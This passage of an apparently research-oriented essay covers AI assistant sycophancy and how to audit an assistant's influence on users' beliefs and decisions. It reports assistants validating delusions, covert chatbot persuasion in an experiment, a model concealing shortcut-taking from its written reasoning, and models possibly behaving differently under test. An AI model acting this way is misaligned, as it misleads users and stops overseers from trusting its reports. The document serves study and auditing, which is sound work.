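| 4 | Dangerous | One each way | Danger | 69% |
| 5 | Dangerous | One each way | Danger | 77% |
| 6 | Dangerous | One each way | Danger | 84% |

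Of the 12 facts the assistant saw, seven pointed to safety and five to danger. A person who had seen them all would put the chance of danger at 31 per cent. The user hears six true reports and does the arithmetic correctly. Her only error is about how the assistant chose the reports, but it leads her to put the chance at 84 per cent.

This user was a little unlucky, but in this model such bad luck makes more of it likely. When she says "dangerous", the assistant reports danger if at least one of the two facts points that way, which happens in 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of rounds. When she says "safe", it reports danger only if both facts do, which happens in 0.4² = 16 per cent of rounds. At the start she is equally likely to say either, so 40 per cent of reports favour danger, the same as with an impartial assistant. Once her belief in danger reaches 77 per cent, 53 per cent of reports favour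 danger, and the conversation is more likely to move her further from the truth than back towards it.

If such conversations could go on forever, about 15 per cent of users would at some point reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood, compared with 0.8 per cent of users with an impartial assistant. The assistant in the model supports whatever the user has just said, without trying to persuade them, and the drift happens because the user and the assistant influence each other.

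### Why a warning may not be enough

Telling users that assistants can be sycophantic helped, but did not always solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues gave their users full knowledge of the assistant's strategy except for the value of π, which they had to estimate while also working out whether the vaccine was safe. Far fewer of these users became sure of the falsehood, but when the assistant could lie, the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher values, the assistant agreed so often that users recognised the sycophancy.

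A truthful assistant was harder to catch than a lying one and misled informed users more often, apparently because its selective replies look much like impartial ones. Suppose a user keeps saying that the vaccine is dangerous. An impartial assistant will support her 60 per cent of the time if she is right, while one that always selects in her favour will support her 64 per cent of the time if she is wrong. She would need a very long conversation to tell the two cases apart.

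She could do it quickly by saying the opposite of what she believes. If the vaccine is dangerous and the assistant is impartial, the assistant will support a claim of safety 40 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if the vaccine is safe and the assistant selects. In the model, though, she chooses what to say at random, in proportion to her confidence, so she makes this informative remark less often as her belief drifts. Some real users do test an assistant this way, including some in the Reddit discussions of ChatGPT.

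Economists have studied a similar problem in a model called Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run can win more convictions from a perfectly rational judge, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy, because the judge still doesn't know what the other investigations would have found.

Some real cases fit the model. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe during weeks of conversation with a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral into delusion.

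### Which assumptions matter

The most questionable assumption is the even prior. Few people start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they live in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger prior belief in the truth makes delusion less common but leaves the pattern the same. With a truthful assistant that always selects, however, a strong enough prior reverses the pattern. If the user starts out giving the false answer an 8 per cent chance, she has about a 0.02 per cent chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of it, against 0.07 per cent with an impartial assistant, because she will mostly say true things and the assistant will mostly support them.

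The model therefore explains how an assistant strengthens a leaning someone already has better than it explains how people acquire strange beliefs. It applies most directly to undecided people, such as the user who has 50 reasons for leaving her job and 50 for staying.

The user in the model also has no other source of information. A friend who disagreed every few rounds would slow her drift or stop it. Most users talk to other people, although Torres lost that check when he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The facts in the model are also equally strong and independent of each other, whereas a real person might discount the fifth story about a severe allergic reaction because it adds little to the first four.

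The value of π is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues use a rough figure of 50 to 70 per cent for leading models, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that the same study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases, on questions about medicine and mathematics, but that the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent. Neither figure measures how often an assistant picks the fact a user would like best.

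### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The strongest evidence against worrying about quiet influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

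Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also calculated how far each would have shifted a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 percentage points and the covert argument by 1, with a confidence interval for the covert argument from −1.6 to 3.7, so its true effect may be zero.

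Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to make its argument. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the service. But even among people who received the argument because they were in the covert group, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations.

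Repeated exposure didn't seem to have a cumulative effect either. The third of people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. None of the seven surveys during the eight weeks found a detectable effect. The covert persuasion was brief as well as rare, with a median of 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

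People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that the service felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment is good evidence that an occasional hidden nudge on a subject people rarely mention has little effect. It is weaker evidence about subjects that users bring up themselves. If someone discusses her marriage with an assistant every evening, the assistant can nudge her each time without having to introduce the subject. Velez and colleagues tested direct discussion of a subject in a smaller study before the main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented social media favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

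### Arguing against a view and encouraging one

The covert chatbot argued against what people believed, while an assistant that uses selective reinforcement encourages something the user has already said. These may have quite different effects, and it isn't obvious which effect should be larger.

An assistant has less room to strengthen a view than to weaken it when the user already holds it strongly. If someone rates her support for a policy at 90 out of 100, her rating can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90, and she has probably heard most of the arguments on her own side. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken their views on matters such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken a view reduced people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen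 one had no detectable effect.

That conflicts with Rathje and colleagues, who found that affirming chatbots made people more certain. The studies used different topics and models, and their chatbots may also have differed in how one-sided their facts were. But anyone who claims that assistants reliably entrench people's opinions has to explain why this large experiment found no sign of it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice in 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and offering more considerations for whichever choice the person was leaning towards. Yet on average the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which the vast majority of the experts the researchers surveyed had failed to predict.

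One possible explanation is that people respond to what is new to them. Suppose a user already has three reasons for leaving her job. An assistant lists four reasons for leaving, including her three, and two for staying. The list favours leaving by two to one, but she has learned one new reason to leave and two new reasons to stay. A selective assistant could therefore make her less sure about leaving, as long as it included some reasons to stay.

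A listener that only reflects what a user says is different because it gives her no new reasons. It can influence her only by showing what it values, keeping her on one subject, or making some of her own thoughts easier to recall. The attitude experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, in which an interviewer merely said "good", are closer to this than most experiments with AI.

People are also less suspicious of encouragement than of argument. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw bias in chatbots that disagreed with them but not in those that agreed. A small effect that nobody resists might therefore last longer, but Velez and colleagues found no build-up, which is a reason not to assume that it would grow.

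All of these experiments treated people as having one view, which the assistant supported or opposed. But Rogers's clients and the user considering leaving her job usually expressed views on both sides. An assistant that develops only her reasons for leaving encourages one of her views at the expense of the other. If she is undecided, this could settle her decision without contradicting her. No experiment described here tested this possibility.

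### Evidence from ordinary use

Experiments last minutes or weeks and mostly avoid people in crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call it disempowerment when an assistant leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so they mainly had Claude models rate the potential for disempowerment.

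Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe kinds, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. A reader who saw only averages across all conversations could miss this difference, since software made up around 40 per cent of use.

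In conversations that might distort users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and Claude rarely made things up outright. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. Most of these conversations escalated this way. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages mostly stayed at the same level.

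This escalation is the closest parallel in everyday use to a favoured kind of statement becoming more frequent. As in Murray's study of Herbert Bryan, however, the responses may not have caused the change. A user who is already developing a theory of persecution will make larger claims as the conversation goes on, giving the assistant more to confirm. Moore and colleagues' logs of conversations with delusional users have the same problem. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare what users said after Claude confirmed a suspicion with what they said after it questioned a similar one.

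Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most showed no regret. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that seemed not to be their own, often by sending messages Claude had drafted. They often regretted it at once and felt that the messages weren't really theirs.

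These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. But the study can't show that Claude caused the beliefs, because it had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't used an assistant, and each transcript covered only one conversation. More than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose test because the scale had only four levels. A rating of "mild" would pass if the human had chosen "none", "mild" or "moderate".

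Collections of cases give detail that these statistics lack. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of what the press calls AI psychosis, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. A clinical case series, in which doctors describe several patients with a similar illness, can add medical histories and relatives' observations, which help to establish whether someone was already unwell or was taking a drug that might explain the symptoms. Torres, for example, was already using ketamine when the chatbot advised him to take more.

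Neither kind of collection can show how often this happens or how much of it is due to the assistant. Both include people because something went wrong, and a patient may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming ill. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many people talk to an assistant as much as Torres did and stay well, and how many develop similar beliefs without one.

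## How can conversational influence be audited?

An audit of an assistant has to test whether it responds more favourably to some statements than to others, and whether users change as a result. The auditor first defines the kinds of statement and reply, then compares replies to matched prompts, then counts sequences of these statements and replies in real conversations, and finally runs an experiment that varies which statements the assistant develops. Anyone with an account and a spreadsheet can do the first two steps. The third requires conversation logs, and the fourth requires volunteers.

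### Step one: define the kinds of statement and reply

Suppose the audit concerns users who are deciding whether to leave a job. The auditor writes down what counts as a statement for leaving, for staying or for neither, with examples of hard cases. "I updated my CV last night", for instance, could be a step towards leaving or just news. Either label is acceptable if the auditor chooses it before seeing how the assistant responded to such remarks. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to label the warmly received ones in whichever way widens the gap between the assistant's responses to the two sides.

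Auditors also need to define the types of reply. A reply might count as an elaboration if it adds at least one reason, consequence or plan that the user hadn't mentioned, and as an acknowledgement if it only restates the remark or sympathises.

Moore and colleagues drew their codes from the logs they were studying. They began with 53, compared their own labels with an AI model's over three rounds, and ended with 28, each with a description and examples of messages that did and did not fit. This is sensible for describing unfamiliar conversations, but writing and testing definitions on the same logs is risky in an audit, because some of the many possible definitions will show a gap by chance. The auditor can write the definitions using a tenth of the conversations, freeze them, and count only in the rest.

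The plan should also name one main measure. Scoring each of 20 topics on five measures makes 100 comparisons, and about five of these will be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the assistant treats both sides identically.

Singh and colleagues registered their plan before the main study of how models respond to users' attachment. They had decided to drop any signal on which their two AI judges agreed too little in a pilot. Agreement was lower in the full study, and two of the signals they had kept would have missed the same cutoff. They also changed their statistical tests, and the number of comparisons rose from 99 to 160. Because they registered a plan and reported where they departed from it, readers can see which results to trust less.

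### Step two: compare replies to paired prompts

A paired-prompt test is easiest to interpret when both prompts contain the same facts. One might read, "My job pays well but bores me, and I like my colleagues. I'm leaning towards leaving." The other is identical except that it ends with "staying". If one prompt included a reason for leaving and the other a different reason for staying, the assistant might be responding to the better reason.

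A third version, ending "I can't decide", helps show which side the assistant treats unusually. If people leaning towards leaving get 200 words and everyone else gets 150, the assistant is giving extra attention to leaving rather than cutting short the people who want to stay.

| Score | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether the reply endorses the user's leaning, questions it or does neither |
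| Warmth | How well the reply responds to what the user feels, whatever it advises |
| Length | Number of words |
| Elaboration | Number of new points for leaving and for staying |
| Next question | Whether the closing question or offer takes the user towards leaving, staying or neither |

Agreement and warmth are easy to confuse. *FIGS*, a benchmark that scores them separately, uses two checks that an auditor could apply by hand. To check agreement, the auditor deletes the sentence that most favours the user's view. If the recommendation stays the same, the agreement was minor. To check warmth, the auditor removes the warm words and considers whether the reply still responds to the person who wrote the message.

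The two scores can move in opposite directions. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prioritise accuracy cut its sycophancy failures in *FIGS* from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent of the relevant conversations, but its failures to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. A score that counted warmth as sycophancy would have shown only an improvement.

Auditors should score the counsellor's or assistant's next question separately, because it can steer the user without expressing an opinion. "When could you hand in your notice?" and "What would you miss?" are both polite and neutral in tone, but the first explores leaving a job and the second explores reasons to stay. An auditor can hide the user's message and still ask a rater which option each question explores.

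Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor should send each prompt several times, in fresh conversations with memory switched off, and average the scores. Forty pairs with different jobs and wordings are much more informative than a thousand repeats of one pair, which show only how the assistant treats that pair. If replies to the leaving version are 30 words longer on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 60 words across the 40 pairs, its standard error is 60/√40, or about 9.5 words. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 49 words.

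OpenAI and Anthropic have published political evaluations that rely on similar comparisons, and extending these evaluations to private decisions mostly requires writing new pairs. The auditor should test the public app as well as the API, because Klem and Peters found that the same company's model could behave quite differently in the two.

Testing only the first reply is not enough, because an assistant might answer both opening messages even-handedly and begin to favour one side only when the user pushes. In *FIGS*, 94 per cent of the sycophancy failures that the judge pointed to came after the first reply. The auditor can add four follow-up messages to each pair, matched in the same way, although a fixed script will sometimes sound odd because it ignores the assistant's replies.

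### Step three: count sequences in logs

An auditor can use paired prompts to test how an assistant answers invented messages, and logs to study how it answered its users. The auditor labels each statement and reply in the logs, then calculates transition probabilities, such as the chance that the assistant elaborates after a statement in favour of leaving.

Such a probability is of little use unless the auditor compares it with what would be expected if replies didn't depend on the kind of statement. The expected number of elaborations after statements in favour of leaving would then be the number of those statements multiplied by the overall rate of elaboration. But an overall rate pooled across many users can be misleading. If people who write long, detailed messages receive more elaboration on everything and are also more likely to favour leaving, the pooled figures will show a gap even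 if the assistant treats both sides alike in every conversation.

Shuffling avoids this problem. The auditor keeps each conversation's statements in order, shuffles its reply labels at random, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 20 shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, a gap that size would arise about 2 per cent of the time when replies and statements are unrelated. The method still gives false alarms if statements in favour of leaving and elaborated replies both become more common towards the end of a conversation. Shuffling only within short stretches of each conversation reduces this risk.

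Moore and colleagues used a wider window, comparing the probability that a given kind of message appeared at least once in the next three messages with the usual probability. A wider window catches delayed responses but shrinks large ratios. Suppose one kind of reply normally has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each message, and a 50 per cent chance after a declaration of love. The ratio for a single message is ten. Over three messages, the chances are 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³) and 88 per cent (1 − 0.5³), so the ratio is only about six.

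Auditors also need to state whether a ratio compares probabilities or odds. When a probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the event becomes five times as likely, but its odds become nine times as high, rising from 1:9 to 1:1. Moore and colleagues describe their results in the text as how many times "more likely" a reply becomes, but in a caption as odds ratios. They also give two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts, 33.3 per cent in one place and 17 per cent in another. A table of raw counts beside each ratio would let readers settle such questions.

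A second set of transitions tracks how the user responds to the assistant. After a user makes a statement in favour of leaving, an auditor can compare how often their next relevant statement also favours leaving when the assistant elaborated on the first one and when it only acknowledged it. Because both cases start from the same kind of statement, the comparison partly controls for the user's own tendency to continue in that direction.

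### Step four: vary the elaboration at random

Only an experiment can remove the rest of that momentum. It follows the plan of Skinner's test and has three phases. In the baseline phase, the assistant treats reasons for leaving and reasons for staying alike. In the middle phase, each volunteer is randomly assigned an assistant that mainly elaborates one side or the other. In the final phase, the assistant treats both sides alike again.

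The count from the final phase matters most. During the middle phase, a user may say more in favour of leaving merely because each elaboration invites another remark on the subject, an effect Caracena called eliciting. If the groups still differ in the final phase, when the invitations are equal, the earlier replies had an effect that continued after they stopped.

People don't always believe what they say, so a separate survey two weeks later can ask how likely they are to leave their jobs, with that question placed among others on different subjects. Another survey after six months could ask whether they left.

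The auditor should also code a sample of the assistant's replies to check that it followed its instructions. The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who stopped using the assistant. If the people who dropped out were those who disliked the assistant ignoring their reasons for staying, excluding them would make the assistant look more persuasive than it was.

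Detecting a small effect requires many participants. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of equal size, each group needs roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people. Detecting a 3-point difference on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 therefore requires about 1,100 people per group. If people's answers before and after the experiment correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces this to about 400. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 standard deviations for covert argument. Detecting an effect that small would require nearly 14,000 people per group without the adjustment.

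The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because it could push somebody towards resigning. The auditor should tell volunteers beforehand that the assistant's behaviour may vary, and afterwards exactly how it did. The auditor could choose decisions with lower stakes, such as which of two hobbies to take up, but the results might not generalise well to decisions about jobs or marriages.

### An audit with invented numbers

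An auditor obtains 40 conversations, each from a different user who is deciding whether to leave a job. Each user makes 20 relevant statements. The auditor codes the 800 statements and the replies to them, producing this table.

| User's statement | Elaborated | Only acknowledged | Total | Rate of elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For leaving | 312 | 168 | 480 | 65% |
| For staying | 144 | 176 | 320 | 45% |
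| All | 456 | 344 | 800 | 57% |

If the assistant had treated both sides alike, the auditor would expect it to elaborate on 57 per cent of the 480 statements for leaving, or about 274, and on about 182 of the statements for staying. It elaborated on 312 statements for leaving and 144 for staying. Those are rates of 65 and 45 per cent, so the estimated gap is 20 percentage points.

The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives √(0.65 × 0.35/480 + 0.45 × 0.55/320) = 0.035, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is 13 to 27 points. This interval is too narrow because the formula treats the 800 statements as independent, but they come from only 40 people.

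A safer method is to calculate a gap for each user and treat the 40 gaps as the data. Suppose their average is also 20 points and their standard deviation is 38. The standard error is 38/√40, or 6 points, and the interval widens to about 8 to 32 points. The assistant has almost certainly been elaborating more on statements in favour of leaving, but the size of the difference is unclear.

The auditor next looks at what users said after each statement for leaving, excluding the last statement in each conversation. The assistant had elaborated on 300 of these statements, and the user's next statement was also for leaving 210 times (70 per cent). It had only acknowledged another 160, and the next statement was for leaving 96 times (60 per cent). The simple formula gives an interval of roughly 1 to 19 points for the 10-point difference, but the interval would probably include zero if the auditor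 allowed for the small number of users, so the logs are only weak evidence of influence.

The auditor recruits 300 volunteers whose reasons for leaving and staying are evenly split at first. For 150 of them, chosen at random, the assistant elaborates on 80 per cent of reasons for leaving and 40 per cent of reasons for staying. For the other 150, it reverses these rates. In the final phase, 56 per cent of the first group's statements favour leaving, compared with 50 per cent of the second group's. If users' shares have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is 22 × √(2/150), or 2.5 points. The estimated effect is 6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 11.

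Two weeks later, people in the first group put their chance of leaving at 54 out of 100 on average, and people in the second put it at 51. With a standard deviation of 25, the interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −3 to 9. Reporting this as "no effect on beliefs" would be wrong, because the interval includes effects of up to about 9 points, which could matter a great deal to someone who was undecided. The audit found that the assistant favoured one side and that this kind of favouring can change what people say for a while, but it was too small to tell whether their beliefs changed.

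### How the same audit could mislead

The 20-point gap in the table might be unrelated to which side the user took. Suppose a rater who doesn't know the audit's purpose sorts the reasons into strong and weak. "The company has stopped paying overtime" might be a strong reason, and "Mondays are horrible" a weak one.

| Quality of reason | For leaving: elaborated | For staying: elaborated |
|---|---|---|
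| Strong | 270 of 360 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Weak | 42 of 120 (35%) | 84 of 240 (35%) |
| All | 312 of 480 (65%) | 144 of 320 (45%) |

The assistant treated the two sides identically within each row. It elaborated more on leaving overall because these users had better reasons to leave. Most people would want an adviser to respond to strong reasons, and the rules in *FIGS* likewise require equal scrutiny of evidence on both sides but not equal weight. An auditor who required equal rates of elaboration would make the assistant pad the weaker case.

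Someone has to decide which reasons are strong, and a rater who has always wanted to resign may find the reasons for leaving a job more convincing. Paired prompts with identical facts largely avoid this problem when neither choice is clearly better, but opposite answers to a factual question aren't equally good. An assistant should agree more readily that vaccines are safe than that they are dangerous, even though it would then fail a test of identical treatment.

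A trend already under way can produce a different mistake. Suppose each user's 20 statements are divided into four blocks of five, and the share for leaving rises from 48 to 56 to 64 to 72 per cent, which averages 60 per cent as in the table. Suppose also that the assistant treats both sides alike for the first ten statements and favours leaving after that. In a simple comparison, the share for leaving rises from 52 per cent before the change to 68 per cent after it, which looks like an effect of the favouritism. But the share was already rising by 8 points a block, and that trend alone would have produced the 64 and 72 per cent in the last two blocks, so the favouritism added nothing.

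Extending a straight line from two blocks is a guess, since the users might otherwise have levelled off. Random assignment is better because both groups have the same existing trend on average, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's results from the other's.

A rater's expectations can also create a gap. Suppose that 40 per cent of replies are clearly elaborations, 40 per cent are clearly acknowledgements and 20 per cent could be either, whether they follow statements for leaving or for staying. The only rater suspects that the assistant favours leaving, so she counts three quarters of the doubtful replies as elaborations after statements for leaving, and one quarter after statements for staying. Her elaboration rates are 55 and 45 per cent, and her coding accounts for the whole 10-point difference.

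Seeing the assistant's reply can also bias how a rater labels the user's statement. Suppose a user writes, "Things have been strange at work," and the assistant replies with advice on finding another job. A rater who reads both may label the user's remark as a statement in favour of leaving because the assistant took it that way. The exchange then counts as evidence that the assistant elaborates on such statements. Raters should therefore label a user's statement without seeing the reply that follows. The AI annotator that Moore and colleagues used avoided this bias because it received each message with only the three before it.

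Replies are harder to judge blind, because raters must see what the user said to tell whether a reply elaborates on it. Truax's raters had the same difficulty when they scored Rogers's empathy. The auditor can partly hide which side a statement favours by replacing words such as "leave" and "stay" with "option A" and "option B", and swapping the labels at random between conversations. Some remarks will still reveal the side, since a remark about boredom sounds like a reason to leave. Using two raters with opposite sympathies would at least show how much the estimate depends on the rater.

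### Using AI models as annotators

Few people can read hundreds of thousands of messages, so auditors increasingly give the codebook to an AI model. Moore and colleagues had the model score how well each message matched each code from 0 to 10. For most codes they counted a score of 7 or above as a match, but for the more sensitive ones they raised the threshold to 9, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

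To check the model's annotations, they coded 560 messages themselves, half of which the model had flagged and half chosen at random. The model agreed with them only slightly less than they agreed with one another, and it matched their majority verdict 77.9 per cent of the time. Even in a study of large patterns, the effect of such errors depends on how they are distributed.

If an annotator produces false positives and false negatives at the same rate for both kinds of statement, real gaps will look smaller than they are. At 77.9 per cent accuracy, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 11. If the annotator makes more mistakes on one kind of statement, it can show a gap that doesn't exist, as the biased rater did. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of replies to each kind of statement by hand and compare the error rates, instead of relying on one overall accuracy figure.

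Labels for rare kinds of message need extra checking. The annotator flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read all of them confirmed 82. It did better on suicidal thoughts, where they confirmed 69 of 81. These checks removed false alarms but could not recover messages the annotator had missed, which could include euphemistic hints at suicide.

Pooling conversations from different models can make judges seem to agree more than they do. Across all 800 conversations that Singh and colleagues ran, their two AI judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, but much of that came from large differences between the eight models, which both judges could detect. Among conversations with the same model, the correlation averaged only 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The within-model correlation is the relevant one for auditing one assistant's selectivity,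 because such an audit compares replies from the same model. The judges also disagreed about how much the models differed, with one finding that the highest-scoring model encouraged attachment 7.1 times as much as the lowest and the other finding 2.4 times as much.

The judge in *FIGS* agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another. On held-out conversations, its weighted kappa was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for the handling of users' feelings, while people's pooled agreement was 0.60 and 0.61. But the judge may still miss the same things people miss. If most people find one side's reasons more natural to discuss, a judge trained on what people write may treat them as more natural too.

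### Simulated users

An AI model can also play the user. This is inexpensive, exposes nobody to harm, and allows longer conversations than a fixed script does. In *FIGS*, the simulated user has a biography, a way of writing and a plan for applying pressure, and adapts the plan to the assistant's replies over five exchanges. For the job question, an auditor could create pairs of simulated users with the same history and manner who differ only in which choice they lean towards.

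The two simulated users, one who wants to leave and one who wants to stay, would have to press equally hard. If the simulator argues more fluently for leaving, or gives up sooner when it plays the user who wants to stay, that could explain any difference in the assistant's replies. Raters can check whether the pressure was equal by reading only the simulated users' messages, with each user's side disguised.

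The sycophancy rates in *FIGS* were similar with three different simulators, but stronger simulators exposed more failures to respond to users' feelings. Repeating the test changed the sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points and the other rates by 4 to 11. An auditor who runs each conversation only once could mistake this variation for a difference between two sides.

Designers also tend to choose scenarios that cause trouble. *FIGS* built each scenario twice and, when only one version made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. This selection makes the test demanding, but the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem. It may also bias the results against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models tested.

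Singh and colleagues instructed their simulated users to keep escalating even when the assistant resisted. They used a more capable model to play them because smaller models tended to fall out of character. Conversations lasted at most 12 exchanges, whereas real attachments can develop over months of daily use. Some conversations ended early because the assistant refused so firmly that continuing would have been implausible, so the later exchanges come disproportionately from assistants that went along with the user.

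Simulated users can help test whether an assistant favours some statements, but not whether people change as a result. If a simulated user's script tells it to become more attached, its attachment isn't evidence that the assistant influenced it. Without a script, the simulated user is still a language model, so its reactions don't show how a person would change.

### Automated auditors

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate. One AI model, the auditor, then creates a scenario and plays the user in a conversation with the model under test. The auditor also supplies the results of any software tools that the tested model tries to use, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different message. Another model scores the transcripts on a list of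 concerns, including sycophancy.

To audit influence, a researcher might instruct Petri to hold a long conversation as someone torn between two jobs and see whether the assistant starts to develop only one option. Because Petri can return to an earlier point in a conversation, it also allows a paired-prompt test with a realistic history. The auditor could take the same conversation up to its tenth message, send "I think I'll leave" in one branch and "I think I'll stay" in the other, and compare what follows.

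Petri is better at finding suspicious behaviour than at measuring how common it is. An auditor that adapts its messages to find problems will produce conversations that differ in many ways, and it will find more problems the longer it searches. If Petri finds an assistant that keeps offering to draft resignation letters, the researcher should write fixed pairs to test that behaviour, then count the offers in new conversations.

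A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that their models had detected that the user was simulated, but a model could detect this without mentioning it. Comparing test conversations with real logs is a better check, if the auditor can get the logs.

### Measuring inside the model

Some differences may appear in a model's internal activity before they are obvious in its words. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues showed how to find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get the trait's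 persona vector.

To score a new reply, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the vector and adds the results. For example, a vector of (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (2, 1) give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Real models use thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. An auditor could compare the average score of replies to statements in favour of leaving with the average for statements in favour of staying. A consistent difference would suggest that the assistant was more inclined to please one group.

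If the vector was built from examples of flattery, the score may reflect cheerful language as well as deference. It also measures sycophancy in general, so it can miss a bias in an assistant that is equally sycophantic to both groups but gives one of them better arguments. To measure whether the assistant favours leaving, the auditor would need to build a vector from a new set of contrasting examples and show that its scores predict what the assistant writes.

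Internal measures may be more useful for tracking gradual change. Singh and colleagues describe 2026 research by Lu and others, which found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved a model's activations away from the pattern associated with its usual assistant character. A monitor could detect this movement and flag the transcript for someone to read. This requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot test the leading commercial assistants this way.

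### Why not ask the assistant?

If an auditor asks the assistant whether it favours leaving, the answer is weak evidence for the same reasons as a counsellor's assurance. The assistant also has no record of its replies in thousands of other conversations, and selectivity may be visible only across many of them. It produces this answer in the same way as any other reply, so preference training may have made "I aim to be neutral" a likely answer whether or not it is accurate.

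If a user asks, "You've been pushing me to leave, haven't you?", an assistant that was even-handed may still apologise, because agreeing with the accusation is also sycophantic. The auditor can show how unreliable such answers are by asking some copies of the assistant whether they pushed the user to leave and others whether they pushed the user to stay.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it replies can help, but training may also change what the model writes there. In October 2026 Google reported that its penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered a model's written reasoning during training, and that the model then discussed shortcuts less openly but more often took them without mentioning it.

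An auditor can still use an assistant's explanation of its replies to decide what to test. If the assistant says it elaborated on leaving because the user sounded unhappy, the auditor can test this with pairs of user messages that express equal unhappiness, one about leaving and the other about staying.

### Who can obtain the logs?

Companies hold the conversation logs, and outsiders mostly depend on users to donate theirs. Moore and colleagues collected logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifying details before passing conversations on. They excluded eight logs that were not in English, some in formats they couldn't process, and some without signs of delusion. For some participants, journalists had checked that the events described in the logs happened.

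Donated logs help researchers study what went wrong in particular cases, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an assistant favours one side, because people are more likely to donate conversations they regret. Moore and colleagues urge companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers through secure repositories. A random sample of ordinary conversations would be even more useful for auditing selectivity.

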